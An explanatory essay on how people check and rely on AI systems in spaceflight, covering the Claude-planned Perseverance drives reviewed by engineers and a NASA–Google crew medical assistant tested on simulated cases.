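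Automatic plans are still hard to explain. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes using a language model to describe a lunar rover's route to people who do not know how the planning software works. That could make a plan easier to present at a meeting, but planners would also need to know that the description matched how the software actually chose the route.

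### How engineers checked the AI-planned drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer a rover directly. Human planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints, and the rover steers itself around obstacles between them. A mistake can strand a rover, as happened in 2009, when Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

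*NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2026) explains that the model used orbital images and data on the ground's slope to identify hazards and set the waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers at the laboratory, which runs the mission, tested them on a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

The article's subheading describes the route as planned "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* has a fuller description. Engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover, then reviewed its routes and made minor changes. Part of the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Photographs from the ground, which the model had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than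 the images from orbit, so the rover's drivers planned that part more precisely.

The sand ripples show why a reviewer with separate information is useful. Unlike participants in the simulated Mars landings, the drivers had information that the AI system lacked. The virtual rover could predict some hazards and check whether the commands would work, but it could not warn about a hazard missing from its data.

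Neither account gives much evidence about how people would rely on an AI planner in everyday use. Everyone involved knew these were the first drives of their kind, so they had good reason to check carefully. After a year of good routes, a busy mission planner might look less closely at the ground photographs. The two successful drives are also limited evidence that the original routes were safe, because the engineers had changed them and the rover could avoid some obstacles by itself.

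According to Anthropic, the engineers expect this method to halve route-planning time. The time saved will depend on how much checking people still do. NASA could measure that checking by recording how long each review takes and which changes the drivers make. It could also occasionally put a known hazard in a practice route to see whether reviewers still notice it. Both organisations have an interest in presenting the drives as a success, so these records would be better evidence than either article.

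### A medical assistant for space crews

NASA and Google have developed an AI system called the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, which would help astronauts diagnose and treat medical problems when they cannot easily reach a doctor on Earth. Google Cloud describes it as a proof of concept. In a test reported in 2025, three doctors, one of them also an astronaut, scored its handling of three simulated cases. They gave it 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain.

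Each figure is a score for one case, so 88% does not mean that the assistant would correctly diagnose 88 of 100 ankle injuries. The scores also don't measure what a crew would do with the assistant's advice. If it suggests a pulled muscle when the patient has a kidney stone, a crew member with limited medical training may miss a mistake that a doctor might recognise immediately. Two crews could get very different results from the same assistant if one accepted every diagnosis and the other asked for another examination when the symptoms did not fit.

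Trust in a medical assistant also affects what people tell it. For *Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight*, Wojdecka, Balint and Platt (2025) interviewed 25 experts in fields such as space medicine, astronaut training and engineering. They also held workshops in which three to fifteen people acted out medical problems on a mission to Mars. Nobody used a working assistant; one participant played the AI and others played the crew.

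In one of these scenarios, an astronaut who is due to walk on Mars becomes severely sleep-deprived but hides it to keep their medical information private. The assistant detects unusual sleep patterns, but the astronaut refuses to discuss them. When the astronaut becomes confused, the assistant alerts the crew's medical officer and doctors on Earth. Wojdecka and colleagues propose that astronauts should be able to consult the assistant privately about minor problems, and that rules for when it must alert others should be agreed before launch.

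Astronauts may hide symptoms from the assistant if it reports too much, and its advice will then get worse because it has less information. But if it reports too little, the rest of the crew may not learn of a danger in time. The scenario is invented, so it can't show how often astronauts would hide symptoms, but it does show a problem that a test with honest, cooperative patients would miss.

The workshops also covered what should happen after the assistant makes a mistake. Wojdecka and colleagues recommend that the assistant show the crew what went wrong, such as a faulty reading or two sources that disagreed. The crew could then stop relying on the affected sensor but keep using the assistant.

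Researchers could test whether crews would rely on the medical assistant appropriately by giving trained crew members a series of simulated patients and having the assistant misdiagnose some of them. The crew members would record their own diagnosis, see the assistant's and then choose a treatment. Interviewing them afterwards about cases where they changed their minds would help explain their choices. Some patients should also not mention an embarrassing symptom unless the crew member offers them privacy.
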